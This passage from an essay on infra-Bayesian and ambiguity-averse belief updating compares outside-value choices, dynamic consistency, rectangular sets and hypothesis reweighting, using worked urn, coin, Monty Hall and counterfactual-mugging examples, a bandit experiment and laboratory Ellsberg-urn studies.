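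The rule in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* revises a benchmark distribution by maximum likelihood and leaves the agent with only that one distribution. If several plausible distributions tie for the highest likelihood, the agent selects the one whose conditional probabilities are closest to those of the old benchmark, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with at least 20 blue and at least 10 green, and the benchmark gives green a probability of 2/9. If the agent learns that the ball is not blue, it switches to the distribution with the most green balls, which raises the conditional probability of green from 2/5 to 4/7. The agent preferred a bet on red to a bet on green before the news, and now prefers green. No outside value can produce this reversal, because the agent ranked its options with a single benchmark,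 and the outside value cancels when there is only one distribution.

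## Using the payoff the agent's own plan would have earned

If the agent made a plan before the observation, with an action for everything it might observe, it can set g to the payoff this plan would have earned in each excluded outcome. None of the earlier rules uses this payoff. The constant rules replace it with a fixed number, and full Bayesian updating does without it. The plan's payoff usually varies from outcome to outcome, so the expected value of g can differ between the distributions in the set.

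### Why the plan survives the observation

Suppose the agent's plan yields f* on E and g outside E. Every other option f open in E belongs to an alternative plan that yields f on E and g outside. As shown earlier, an update with outside value g ranks the options in E exactly as the agent ranked the corresponding plans beforehand, so if the agent's plan was best, f* is still best. Each option also has the same governing distribution as its plan did.

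In the urn problem, g is the amount yellow would have paid. The agent bets on black when yellow pays 0 and on red when yellow pays 1, so it keeps both of its plans, which no constant rule allows. In the Monty Hall problem, suppose the contestant planned to switch whichever door the host opened. When the host opens door 3, the excluded outcomes contribute 1/3 for every q, because switching would have won if the car had been behind door 3. Switching adds another 1/3, while staying adds q/3, which may be as low as 0. Switching is therefore worth 2/3 and staying 1/3, the same as before the host acted.

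The argument assumes that the agent's choice in E does not affect its payoffs outside E. Decision problems involving predictors violate this assumption and need the separate treatment given below.

### The running example with two different plans

In the running example, the agent needs to know the average payoff its plan would have earned outside E under A and under B. The following table works through two possibilities. The excluded outcomes have probability 0.5 under A and 0.99 under B, so an expected payoff of 0.9 outside E adds 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 under A, and one of 0.2 adds 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 under B.

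| Expected payoff outside E | Option | Total under A | Total under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 under A, 0.2 under B | f1 | 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60 | 0.009 + 0.198 = 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 under A, 0.2 under B | f2 | 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 | 0.004 + 0.198 = 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 0.1 under A, 0.9 under B | f1 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.009 + 0.891 = 0.900 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 under A, 0.9 under B | f2 | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.004 + 0.891 = 0.895 | 0.45 |

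The agent picks f1 in the first case and f2 in the second. It chooses according to the distribution that is worst for it overall, counting the outcomes that did not happen. In the first case, prospects were poor nearly everywhere under B, so B determined the guarantee, and f1 is better under B. In the second case, the poor prospects were under A instead.

The choice depends only on how much more the excluded outcomes contribute under B than under A. The agent picks f2 if this difference is above 0.146. With a constant outside value k, the difference is 0.49k, so the threshold for k is about 0.298, as found earlier.

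In the first case the agent follows B, although the observation was fifty times as likely under A. The agent can still learn from evidence when learning was part of its best plan. Suppose the agent with two biased coins planned to bet on whichever side came up more often in ten tosses, choosing at random after a tie. By symmetry, this plan had the same expected payoff under both coins. After ten tails, switching to heads would lower the total under the tails-biased coin by 0.9¹⁰ × 0.8, or about 0.28. The agent therefore bets on tails, whereas full Bayesian updating left it indifferent.

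### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Kosoy and Appel introduced the offset with an example where the likelihoods don't matter. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It faces one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

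Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails raises the expected payoff in COPY and does not lower it in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent only has to decide what to say on heads. A plan to always say "tails" has an expected payoff of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. A plan to name the side that came up has an expected payoff of 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" is therefore the better plan, because it guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.5 rather than 0.25.

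Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 0.5, so full Bayesian updating keeps both. Each answer then earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the agent is indifferent. Any constant outside value has the same result, because it adds the same amount in both environments. The plan's own payoff does not. On tails, the plan would have contributed 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these offsets gives

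saying "heads": min(0.5 + 0.5, 0.25 + 0) = 0.25

saying "tails": min(0.5 + 0, 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.5

and the agent says "tails", as planned.

The right answer on heads depends on what the agent would have said on tails. If it had mistakenly committed to saying "heads" on tails, its offsets would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. On heads, saying "heads" would then be worth 0.25 and saying "tails" would be worth 0. Kosoy and Appel point out that here, too, the agent does what its earlier self would have advised, given that mistake.

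The calculations so far allow the agent only deterministic plans. If it can randomize reliably, it does better by saying "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin lands heads, which guarantees 0.625. With the original offsets of 0.5 and 0.25, it chooses the same mixture after it sees the coin.

### Counterfactual mugging

Appel connects the outside value with counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks the agent for money if a coin lands one way, and pays the agent if it lands the other way, but only if the agent would have handed over the money when asked. Before the toss, the agent cares about both sides. Once it knows how the coin landed, an ordinary Bayesian agent stops caring about the other side and refuses to pay. Appel explains that g can differ from 0 because the agent cared about that side when it made its plan.

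Suppose the agent's utility is 0.4 if it pays, 0.5 if it keeps the money, and 1 if it wins the prize. If it does not win the prize on the other side, its utility there is 0.5.

| | Asked for money | Other side of the coin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Agent refuses | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 |

An agent that includes the other side's payoff in its offset pays, because paying is worth 0.7 and refusing is worth 0.5. A constant outside value k would add 0.5k to both options, so the agent would refuse for every k. A constant was enough in Parfit's hitchhiker because the excluded outcome there was always death.

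Each row of the table involves only one distribution, so the outside value should cancel. It doesn't cancel here because the distribution depends on the policy, and a policy of paying makes the prize certain on the other side. The agent must therefore put both policies on the same scale. If it rescaled each policy separately, it would remove the offsets of 0.5 and 0.25 and go back to comparing 0.4 with 0.5.

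This is the approach of updateless decision theory, which evaluates complete policies from the standpoint before any observation. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent that makes the same choices but still has an update rule.

### Keeping forgone branches in view

Economists had argued about forgone payoffs long before. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discussed agents whose preferences violate expected utility even when they know the probabilities. Such preferences are not separable across events, so how much the agent values a payoff in one branch can depend on the payoffs in other branches. Machina held that when an agent has taken a risk and the bad outcome did not happen, the risk is over but still relevant to what the agent wants next. An agent that ignores the branches it can no longer reach would treat the risk as if it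 had never existed, and might then abandon its plan.

Machina and Schmeidler extended the proposal to unknown probabilities in 1992. In Hanany and Klibanoff's presentation of that rule, an agent whose chosen plan pays g outside E prefers f to h after learning E exactly when it previously preferred "f on E, g outside" to "h on E, g outside". The infra-Bayesian update gives the same ranking when it uses the plan's own payoff, and it stores the forgone payoffs in the offsets.

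Hanany and Klibanoff wanted the update to produce an ordinary set of distributions, with no offsets. They get dynamic consistency by discarding distributions, and which ones they discard depends on the agent's plan.

1. Find the distributions in the original set under which the plan's option in E is at least as good as every feasible alternative with the same payoffs outside E.
2. Choose one of these and apply Bayes' rule to it.
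3. Add the Bayesian update of any other distribution in the original set, provided that it gives the planned option a conditional value at least as high as the distribution chosen in step 2 does.

To keep as much ambiguity as possible, the agent uses step 2 to choose the distribution that gives the planned option its lowest conditional value, then adds everything that step 3 allows.

In the running example, f1 and f2 both have a conditional value of 0.6 under the mixture that gives A and B equal weight after Bayes' rule. If the plan was f1, the agent keeps the mixtures that give A at most half the weight, and values f1 at 0.6 and f2 at 0.4. If the plan was f2, it keeps the mixtures that give A at least half, and values f2 at 0.6 and f1 at 0.3. The agent makes the same choices as in the two cases above.

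In the urn, the agent that planned to bet on black keeps the distributions that make black at least as likely as red, so its conditional probability of black runs from 1/2 to 4/7. The agent that planned to bet on red keeps the range from 4/9 to 1/2. Both ranges contain 1/2, so a single updated distribution might serve for both problems if these bets were the only options. Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option, a hedge that pays 19/36 on both black and red, which doesn't change either plan. To prefer black to the hedge after updating, the agent must give black a probability of at least 19/36, and to prefer red it must give black at most 17/36. These ranges don't overlap, so the agent's updated beliefs have to vary with the problem.

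Their rules protect only the best plan, and even a plan that was strictly best can end up tied. They prove that no rule producing an ordinary set of distributions on E can always prevent this. One of their examples, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, shows why. Drawing yellow from the urn gives a payoff of 1/3, and the agent can choose between the following options.

| Payoff on black | Payoff on red | Value before the observation |
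|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.444 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.431 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.417 |

None of the options pays more on red than on black, so a set of distributions over black and red evaluates all three with its lowest probability of black. The top option stays at least as good as the middle one only if that probability is at least 1/2, and at least as good as the bottom one only if it is at most 1/2. So it must be exactly 1/2, which makes all three options worth 1/2. The agent was originally cautious because it did not know the proportions of red and yellow, but a set of distributions over black and red cannot represent yellow. The infra-Bayesian belief state avoids the tie because its offsets retain yellow's contribution.

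Hanany and Klibanoff also prove that a dynamically consistent rule of their kind must depend on the feasible options as well as the plan. Among the feasible options, only those that no other feasible option beats throughout E affect the update. The rule need not depend on which of several equally good plans the agent chose, but removing that dependence can also remove ambiguity. In one of their examples, two tied plans lead to ranges of 0.125 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 7/9 for the probability of one outcome. A rule that treats the tied plans alike has to keep only 0.6, which leaves no ambiguity.

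### When conditioning contradicts the earlier plan

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example in which full Bayesian updating makes an agent worse off whatever it observes. The agent must predict Y, which is 0 or 1, and loses 1 if it is wrong. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it observes X, which is also 0 or 1, but it knows nothing about how X relates to Y.

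Before the observation, the best plan is to ignore X and predict 1, which has an expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution. Once the agent conditions on X = 0, the probability that Y = 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, because the set contains every possible relation between X and Y. The agent then minimizes its largest expected loss by tossing a fair coin to choose its prediction, which has an expected loss of 1/2. The same happens after X = 1, so the agent knows in advance that it will abandon its plan.

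When the outside value is the plan's payoff, the agent that sees X = 0 still counts what it would have lost after X = 1. It therefore predicts 1, which keeps the total loss at 1/3. The loss can reach 2/3 if it tosses a coin and 1 if it predicts 0, because X may be 0 exactly when Y is 1.

Grünwald and Halpern trace the disagreement to two different games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. The bookie picks a distribution from the set before anyone observes X in the first game, and after seeing X in the second. The plan made in advance is an equilibrium strategy in the first game, and conditioning each distribution is one in the second. In their view, neither agent is really inconsistent as long as it knows which game it is playing. Information can even hurt an agent in the second game, because the bookie can make better use of it than the agent can.

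They acknowledge that most agents face no bookie, but the timing of the bookie's move still helps to decide between the rules. In most of the examples here, the unknown facts, such as the urn's contents or the coin's bias, were fixed before the observation. A bookie who moves after the observation is a poor model of these cases, because he could refill the urn after hearing that the ball is not yellow. The plan's own payoff is therefore the better outside value for them, while conditioning suits an agent whose opponent can react to the same observation.

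### Rectangular sets

For some sets the two games coincide. Suppose the agent takes the probabilities of the observations it might make from one member of a set, and the conditional distribution after each observation from any other member. The set is rectangular with respect to those observations if the combination always belongs to the set. Grünwald and Halpern trace the idea back at least to Sarin and Wakker in 1998, and its general form to Epstein and Schneider in 2003.

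With a rectangular set, the worst case inside E and the worst case outside E no longer compete, because one distribution can contain both. Before the observation, a plan is worth

V(f) = min over p(E) of [p(E) × (lowest conditional value of f) + (1 − p(E)) × (lowest conditional value of g outside E)]

If every member gives E positive probability, V(f) rises whenever the lowest conditional value of f rises. The agent therefore ranks its options by their lowest conditional values, as in full Bayesian updating, whatever g is.

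Grünwald and Halpern prove the corresponding result for complete plans. If the set is rectangular, any plan that is best after every observation under full Bayesian updating was also best beforehand. The converse also holds if every distribution gives every observation positive probability. Hanany and Klibanoff show that the rules in their family that keep the most ambiguity reduce to full Bayesian updating when the set is rectangular.

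An agent whose set is not rectangular could enlarge it to make it rectangular. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) proposes this for a group of experts, each represented by one distribution. The group follows the unanimous view if there is one, and otherwise the most pessimistic expert. To avoid later regret, the group adds as many imaginary experts as it can. The enlarged group must agree with the original about how likely each observation is and what to prefer after it, and every original expert must keep a veto. The result is the smallest rectangular set that contains the original.

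Enlarging the set changes the agent's plans as well as its updates. In the running example, suppose again that the plan earns 0.9 outside E under A and 0.2 under B. The enlarged set includes a distribution with B's likelihood, B's payoff outside E and A's conditional values inside E. Including this distribution lowers the value of the plan with f1 from 0.207 to 0.201, below the 0.202 of the plan with f2. The agent now plans to choose f2 from the start, and full Bayesian updating leads to the same choice.

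In the urn example, the enlarged set combines any probability of "not yellow" from 7/12 to 3/4 with any conditional probability of black, given "not yellow", from 4/9 to 4/7. It therefore allows black any probability from 7/27 to 3/7, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. The value of a bet on red or yellow falls from 2/3 to 4/7, while the value of a bet on black or yellow stays at 7/12. The agent now prefers to bet on black or yellow, which reverses one of the two typical preferences that the set was meant to explain.

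### Objections and replies

A critic can ask why the agent should follow its earlier plan. In the first case of the running example, the agent picks f1 to protect a guarantee of 0.207, most of which came from outcomes that can no longer happen. If A is true, the agent loses 0.5 in expected utility by doing this, and the evidence favoured A by fifty to one. A consequentialist would say that the excluded outcomes should no longer affect the agent's choice.

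The main reply is that an agent which abandons its plans will sometimes pay to avoid information. In the urn where yellow pays 1, an agent that never hears whether the ball is yellow chooses red or yellow, worth 2/3. If it does hear, and uses full Bayesian updating, it bets on black when the ball is not yellow. This amounts to choosing black or yellow, worth 7/12, so in advance it would give up as much as 1/12 to stay ignorant. Galanis (2019) proves in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that a single agent always welcomes more information exactly when it satisfies one direction of dynamic consistency. This direction requires that if the agent prefers f to g after learning E, and the two pay the same if E does not occur, then it did not strictly prefer g beforehand.

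Galanis also suggests a weaker test to defend ambiguity-averse agents that fail this one. Information is weakly valuable if the agent would accept some mixture of the informed and uninformed choices instead of the uninformed choice alone. The urn agent fails the weaker test too, because giving the informed choice weight a lowers the value from 2/3 to 2/3 − a/12.

Another reply for the consequentialist, which goes back to Robert Strotz in the 1950s, is that a sophisticated agent foresees its later choices and treats them as constraints, so it never makes a plan that it will abandon. But this agent has to accept 7/12 in the urn where an agent that keeps its plan gets 2/3, and it still wants to avoid the news. The objection is therefore strongest against the worst-case rule itself, which led the agent to prefer a guarantee of 0.207 to a likely gain of 0.5 when it first formed its plan.

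Another worry is that beliefs should not depend on utilities. Two agents can start with the same set, see the same evidence, and still reach different belief states because their plans would have earned different utilities in the excluded outcomes. A scientist who reports such a state is partly reporting what was at stake for her. This matters less with a-measures, because only the offsets and the common divisor depend on utilities. A's measure is fifty times as large as B's whatever the plan was, so another agent can adopt the measures and supply its own offsets. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the plan determines which distributions are kept, so the beliefs themselves depend on utilities. The offset does cause trouble for an agent whose goals change later, because it has deleted the excluded outcomes and can't work out what its old plan would have been worth there by its new standards.

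The agent also has to remember forgone payoffs, which takes only one number for each corner of the set. Finding these numbers can take a lot of computation, because the agent needs a complete plan, including what it would do after observations it never makes. In a problem with many stages, this means solving the whole problem before the first observation. If the set is rectangular, the agent doesn't have to do this, because it can solve each branch separately.

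Keeping the plan also doesn't improve a bad one. In the coin example, a plan to say "heads" both times guarantees only 0.25, half of what the best plan guarantees. If the coin lands heads, the agent strictly prefers to continue with the plan. If the coin lands tails, saying "heads" and saying "tails" both guarantee 0.25, so the agent has no reason to switch.

### An agent that stores forgone payoffs

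Aryal and colleagues tested their program, which includes forgone value in its offsets, on several decision problems. At each step the agent computes each candidate policy's lowest expected value and follows the policy for which it is highest.

The main test of learning is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is a trap that sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better but does not assign a probability to the world being risky.

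The comparison agents are Bayesian and do assign a prior probability to a risky world. Greedy agents choose the arm with the highest expected payoff. Thompson sampling agents draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were true. Regret is the expected payoff an agent loses by not following the best policy for the true world.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
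|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson, prior 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

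When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior, and far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so this is equivalent to 99 such pulls. The agent learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids it, because that arm would be the trap in a risky world.

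These results show the benefits and drawbacks of worst-case choice, but they provide little evidence about the outside value. Aryal and colleagues report no run that varies g, and they compare their agent only with a Bayesian one, for which g cancels. The trap problem would also be a weak test of g. The regret figures are consistent with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull of the trap. At that rate, each pull without a catastrophe is almost equally likely in safe and risky worlds, so a constant outside value would add nearly the same amount in both.

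Their other experiments do not isolate the effect of g either. In one, the odds can change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and by design it ignores its past rewards. In another, a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10, the agent correctly takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The agent is given the whole problem in advance, so its measures never change.

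The program handles only stateless problems, in which an action never changes the options available later. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions as future work. One could test the outside value by running the same agent with g = 0, with g = 1, with g set to its own plan's payoff, and with full Bayesian updating. The test problem should resemble the running example, where the hypotheses differ both in how strongly they predicted the observation and in what the agent would have earned if it had not occurred.

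## How the choice reweights rival hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent usually holds several sets of distributions, each a separate hypothesis about the world, and gives them ordinary prior weights. The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested on the bandit problem worked this way. When such an agent observes E, it updates each set and revises its weight, and the outside value affects both steps.

### A prior over sets

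In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy illustrated the structure with an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give the pattern probability 1, so it places no constraint on the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, even if they are too complex for it to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the pattern in the even bits without predicting anything about the odd ones.

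To value an option, the agent finds the worst case inside each hypothesis and averages the results:

value of f = sum over hypotheses i of (weight of i) × (min over p in C_i of E_p[f])

Kosoy points out that the agent could instead merge the hypotheses into one set, made up of every prior-weighted average of one distribution from each hypothesis. The lowest expected utility over this set equals the sum above, because the worst distribution in each hypothesis can be chosen independently of the others.

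Whether two distributions belong to the same hypothesis can therefore affect the agent's choice. In the running example, A and B belonged to one set, and the choice between f1 and f2 depended on k. If A and B are instead separate hypotheses with equal prior weights, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian and picks f2 for every k.

### The mixture theorem

Kosoy and Appel proved that updating the whole mixture gives the same result as updating each hypothesis separately and then reweighting it by its own probability of E relative to g:

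new weight of i = (prior weight of i × gap of i) / (sum of prior weight × gap over all hypotheses)

The gap is V(1) − V(0), as before, but the agent now calculates it separately for each hypothesis. The proof takes only a few lines. Write V_i(f) for the worst-case value, under hypothesis i and before the observation, of the option that pays f on E and g outside. The update formula for a single set rearranges to

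V_i(f) = V_i(0) + (gap of i) × (updated value of f under i)

Averaging over the hypotheses with their prior weights gives the value for the mixture, so

V(f) − V(0) = sum of (prior weight of i) × (gap of i) × (updated value of f under i)

V(1) − V(0) = sum of (prior weight of i) × (gap of i)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one gives the updated value of f under the mixture. This value is the average of the separate updated values, taken with the new weights.

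If every hypothesis is a single distribution p, each gap is p(E), and the theorem becomes Bayes' rule for revising a prior. If a hypothesis contains several distributions, the agent reweights it by its lower probability of E when g = 0 and by its upper probability of E when g = 1, the gaps derived earlier for these constants.

### A precise hypothesis against a vague one

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses with equal prior weights. The precise one gives E a probability of 0.3, while the vague one allows any probability from 0.01 to 0.9. If the agent observes E and uses a constant outside value k, the vague hypothesis has a gap of 0.01 + 0.89k.

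| k | Gap of the precise hypothesis | Gap of the vague hypothesis | New weight of the precise hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.326 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.455 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The change in weight can reverse a decision. Suppose option x has a conditional value of 0.8 under the precise hypothesis and 0.3 under every member of the vague hypothesis, while option y has values of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. With g = 0, x is worth about 0.78 and y about 0.41. With g = 1, x is worth 0.425 and y 0.55.

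An agent that updated each set but kept the prior weights equal would value x at 0.55 and y at 0.5 in both cases. If the excluded outcomes really are worth 1, a plan to choose y is worth 0.73 before the observation and a plan to choose x only 0.655, so this agent would plan to choose y and then choose x. The reweighting therefore helps keep the update dynamically consistent.

Full Bayesian updating of the combined set produces more than one weight for the precise hypothesis. The weight is 0.97 under members whose vague distribution gave E a probability of 0.01, and 0.25 under members whose vague distribution gave E a probability of 0.9. The agent values each option using the weight that is worse for that option, so x is worth 0.425 and y is worth about 0.41. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the members with a probability of 0.9, so it gives the precise hypothesis a weight of 0.25, as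 g = 1 does.

Now suppose E does not happen. The precise hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of 0.7, and the vague one allowed anything from 0.1 to 0.99. The precise hypothesis ends with a weight of 0.875 if the agent gives the excluded outcomes the worst utility, and about 0.41 if it gives them the best. So the precise hypothesis gains weight under the worst-outcome rule and loses weight under the best-outcome rule, whatever the agent observes. A Bayesian agent can't foresee the direction of its own revision in this way, because its expected future weights equal its present ones.

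Here the drift disappears at k = 1/2. The vague hypothesis then has a gap of 0.455 for E and 0.545 for its absence, which add up to 1, as the probabilities of a single distribution would. The two gaps add up to 0.11 at k = 0 and 1.89 at k = 1. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* attributes unsettling updates of imprecise probabilities to a conflict between a rule's assumptions and the inexactness of the model. That fits this case, because the drift grows with the width of the vague hypothesis's range.

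### Ten heads in a row

Small effects of this kind multiply over repeated observations. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the other allows each flip any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6, possibly a different one each time. The coin lands heads ten times. The fair-coin hypothesis gave this a probability of 0.5 to the tenth power, and the vague hypothesis has a lower probability of 0.4 to the tenth power and an upper probability of 0.6 to the tenth power. The agent multiplies the ratio of their weights, vague to precise, by

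with g = 0: (0.4 / 0.5)^10 = 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

with g = 1: (0.6 / 0.5)^10 = 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2

If the hypotheses start with equal prior weights, the weight of the vague hypothesis falls to about 10 per cent under g = 0 and rises to about 86 per cent under g = 1.

Every sequence of ten flips gives the same two ratios, including one with five heads and five tails, so the results don't depend on ten heads looking like evidence of a biased coin. The ratios are the same because, under the vague hypothesis, the chance of either side can be as low as 0.4 or as high as 0.6. After a hundred flips, the ratio is about 5 billion to 1 against the vague hypothesis under g = 0 and about 80 million to 1 in its favour under g = 1.

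Suppose the agent can either bet on heads, winning 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, or take a certain 0.45. The bet is worth 0.5 if the coin is fair and 0.4 in the worst case under the vague hypothesis, so with equal weights the agent is indifferent. After any ten flips, the agent with g = 0 values the bet at about 0.49 and takes it, while the agent with g = 1 values it at about 0.41 and refuses. The agent with g = 0 will keep choosing the bet over the certain 0.45 even if the coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, which makes the bet worth only 0.4, and the agent with g = 1 will keep refusing it even if the coin is fair and the bet is worth 0.5.

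Kosoy told Filan that if the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. The 40 per cent coin lies inside the vague hypothesis, yet the agent with g = 0 ends up almost certain that the coin is fair. However, the agent Kosoy describes uses an offset that tracks its expected utility in the scenarios that did not happen, instead of a constant. Such an agent can plan to stop betting on heads once it has lost too often. Over many flips, this plan earns close to 0.5 per flip if the coin is fair and guarantees close to 0.45 under the vague hypothesis, so it beats both always betting and never betting.

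The data matter more if the vague hypothesis requires the same bias on every flip. Ten heads still give ratios of 0.11 and 6.2, but five heads and five tails now give about 0.82 under g = 0 and exactly 1 under g = 1. The vague hypothesis still cannot gain on the fair coin under g = 0 or lose to it under g = 1. Because the vague hypothesis includes the fair coin, its lower probability is never above the fair coin's and its upper probability is never below it. Discarding the excluded measure therefore penalizes vagueness, while crediting the best utility rewards it.

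The compromise constant k that leaves the two hypotheses' weights unchanged falls as the number of flips grows. It is 1/2 for one flip, about 0.15 for ten heads, and roughly one in 80 million for a hundred heads. The same values hold for any other sequence of the same length if the chance may vary from flip to flip. In this example, any constant above zero eventually favours the vague hypothesis, because the upper probability becomes so much larger than the lower one that even a small weight on it dominates.

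### Hypotheses on which nothing matters

A hypothesis with a gap of zero gets a new weight of zero. With a single set, a zero gap makes the update fail, but an agent with several hypotheses can still update if at least one has a positive gap and a positive prior weight.

Kosoy and Appel count this as an advantage. Taken alone, a hypothesis with a zero gap would give the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. In a broad prior it drops out, and the agent's decision depends only on hypotheses under which its choices make a difference. The agent loses nothing if g is right, because the hypothesis would have added the same amount to the value of every option.

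The value of g affects which hypotheses the update eliminates. One example is a hypothesis of complete ignorance, which allows every distribution over the outcomes. With g = 0, the first informative observation eliminates this hypothesis, because its lower probability for that observation is zero. With g = 1, the update uses its upper probability, which is 1 for any possible observation, so no rival's weight ever increases relative to it. If an agent starts with equal weights on this hypothesis and a fair-coin hypothesis, after ten flips the ignorance hypothesis has 1,024 times the weight of the other. The agent would then judge its options almost entirely by their worst possible outcomes.

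If the options share the same worst outcome, however, the ignorant hypothesis still has no influence on the choice. Appel illustrated this with an agent that gives 95 per cent weight to an ordinary bandit problem and 5 per cent to a hypothesis on which anything could happen, including a meteor that kills the agent. Every action has the same worst case under the meteor hypothesis, so the bandit problem decides. A hypothesis on which a meteor brings permanent bliss whatever the agent does would be equally irrelevant. Such a hypothesis may keep a positive weight after the update, because the gap compares payoffs of 0 and 1 throughout E, even though the agent may have no action that secures either. But the hypothesis adds the same constant to the value of every available option.

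One objection is that some actions, such as saying goodbye to friends, would still be worth something before the meteor struck. If the meteor were one possibility inside the agent's only set, the agent could end up choosing these actions over all others, because the worst-case rule would count only the meteor outcome. The meteor has much less effect as a separate hypothesis with a small weight. Suppose its weight is 0.05, and saying goodbye gains 0.02 if the meteor is coming, while playing the better arm gains 0.4 if it isn't. The weighted gains are 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 and 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the agent plays. It would still say goodbye if doing so barely reduced its gain from playing.

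### Stakes and evidence

A critic can reply that these weights measure stakes, when a posterior weight should measure evidence. Two agents with the same hypotheses, prior and observation can end with weights of 0.97 and 0.25 on the precise hypothesis. The problem is clearest when a hypothesis disappears. If the vague hypothesis had allowed E any probability from 0 to 0.9, g = 0 would have removed it, although some of its members gave E three times the probability that the precise hypothesis did. An agent that later changed its view of the excluded outcomes could not get the hypothesis back.

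The objection applies only to vague hypotheses, and only within limits. For a precise hypothesis, the gap equals the likelihood whatever g is, so the choice of utility cannot change the relative weights of two precise hypotheses. For a vague hypothesis, changing g can move the gap only between the lower and upper probabilities of E. If the vague hypothesis had limited the probability of E to between 0.01 and 0.2, the observation would have favoured the precise hypothesis for every g, by a factor between 1.5 and 30.

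The agent can also narrow the disagreement by dividing a vague hypothesis into smaller ones. Suppose it splits the range from 0.01 to 0.9 at 0.3 and gives each part half of the original weight. After E, the precise hypothesis has a weight of about 0.66 under g = 0 and 0.33 under g = 1, compared with 0.97 and 0.25 without the split. In the coin example, the agent could add a hypothesis that the chance of heads is exactly 0.4. After 40 heads in a hundred flips, the weight of this hypothesis relative to the fair coin's would rise by a factor of about 7.5, whatever the value of g. But the agent must assign prior weights to the parts of each division, and it may have adopted the vague hypothesis because it had no basis for such weights.

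## What experiments show about people's updating

Economists have tested in the laboratory which distributions people keep after an observation, and whether people still count payoffs they can no longer receive. The results describe behaviour but cannot show which outside value is rational, because a majority can be mistaken, and a subject who abandons a plan might regret it once someone points out the conflict.

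### A dynamic Ellsberg urn

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, turned Ellsberg's urn into a task with four questions. A bucket holds 30 table tennis balls. Ten are yellow, and the other 20 are blue or green in a proportion the subjects do not know. A correct bet pays €4.

1. Bet on "yellow or green", or on "blue or green".
2. Bet on yellow, or on blue.
3. Repeat question 1, supposing you learn that the ball is not green.
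4. Repeat question 2, supposing you learn that the ball is not green.

Both options win on green in questions 1 and 3, and neither does in questions 2 and 4. Once green is ruled out, questions 3 and 4 offer the same choice between yellow and blue.

Suppose a subject uses the worst-case rule and thinks there could be any number of blue balls from 0 to 20. In question 2, a bet on yellow has 10 winning balls and a bet on blue may have none, so the subject bets on yellow. In question 1, "yellow or green" may have only 10 winning balls, while "blue or green" always has 20, so the subject picks "blue or green". Economists call this preference for bets with known chances ambiguity aversion.

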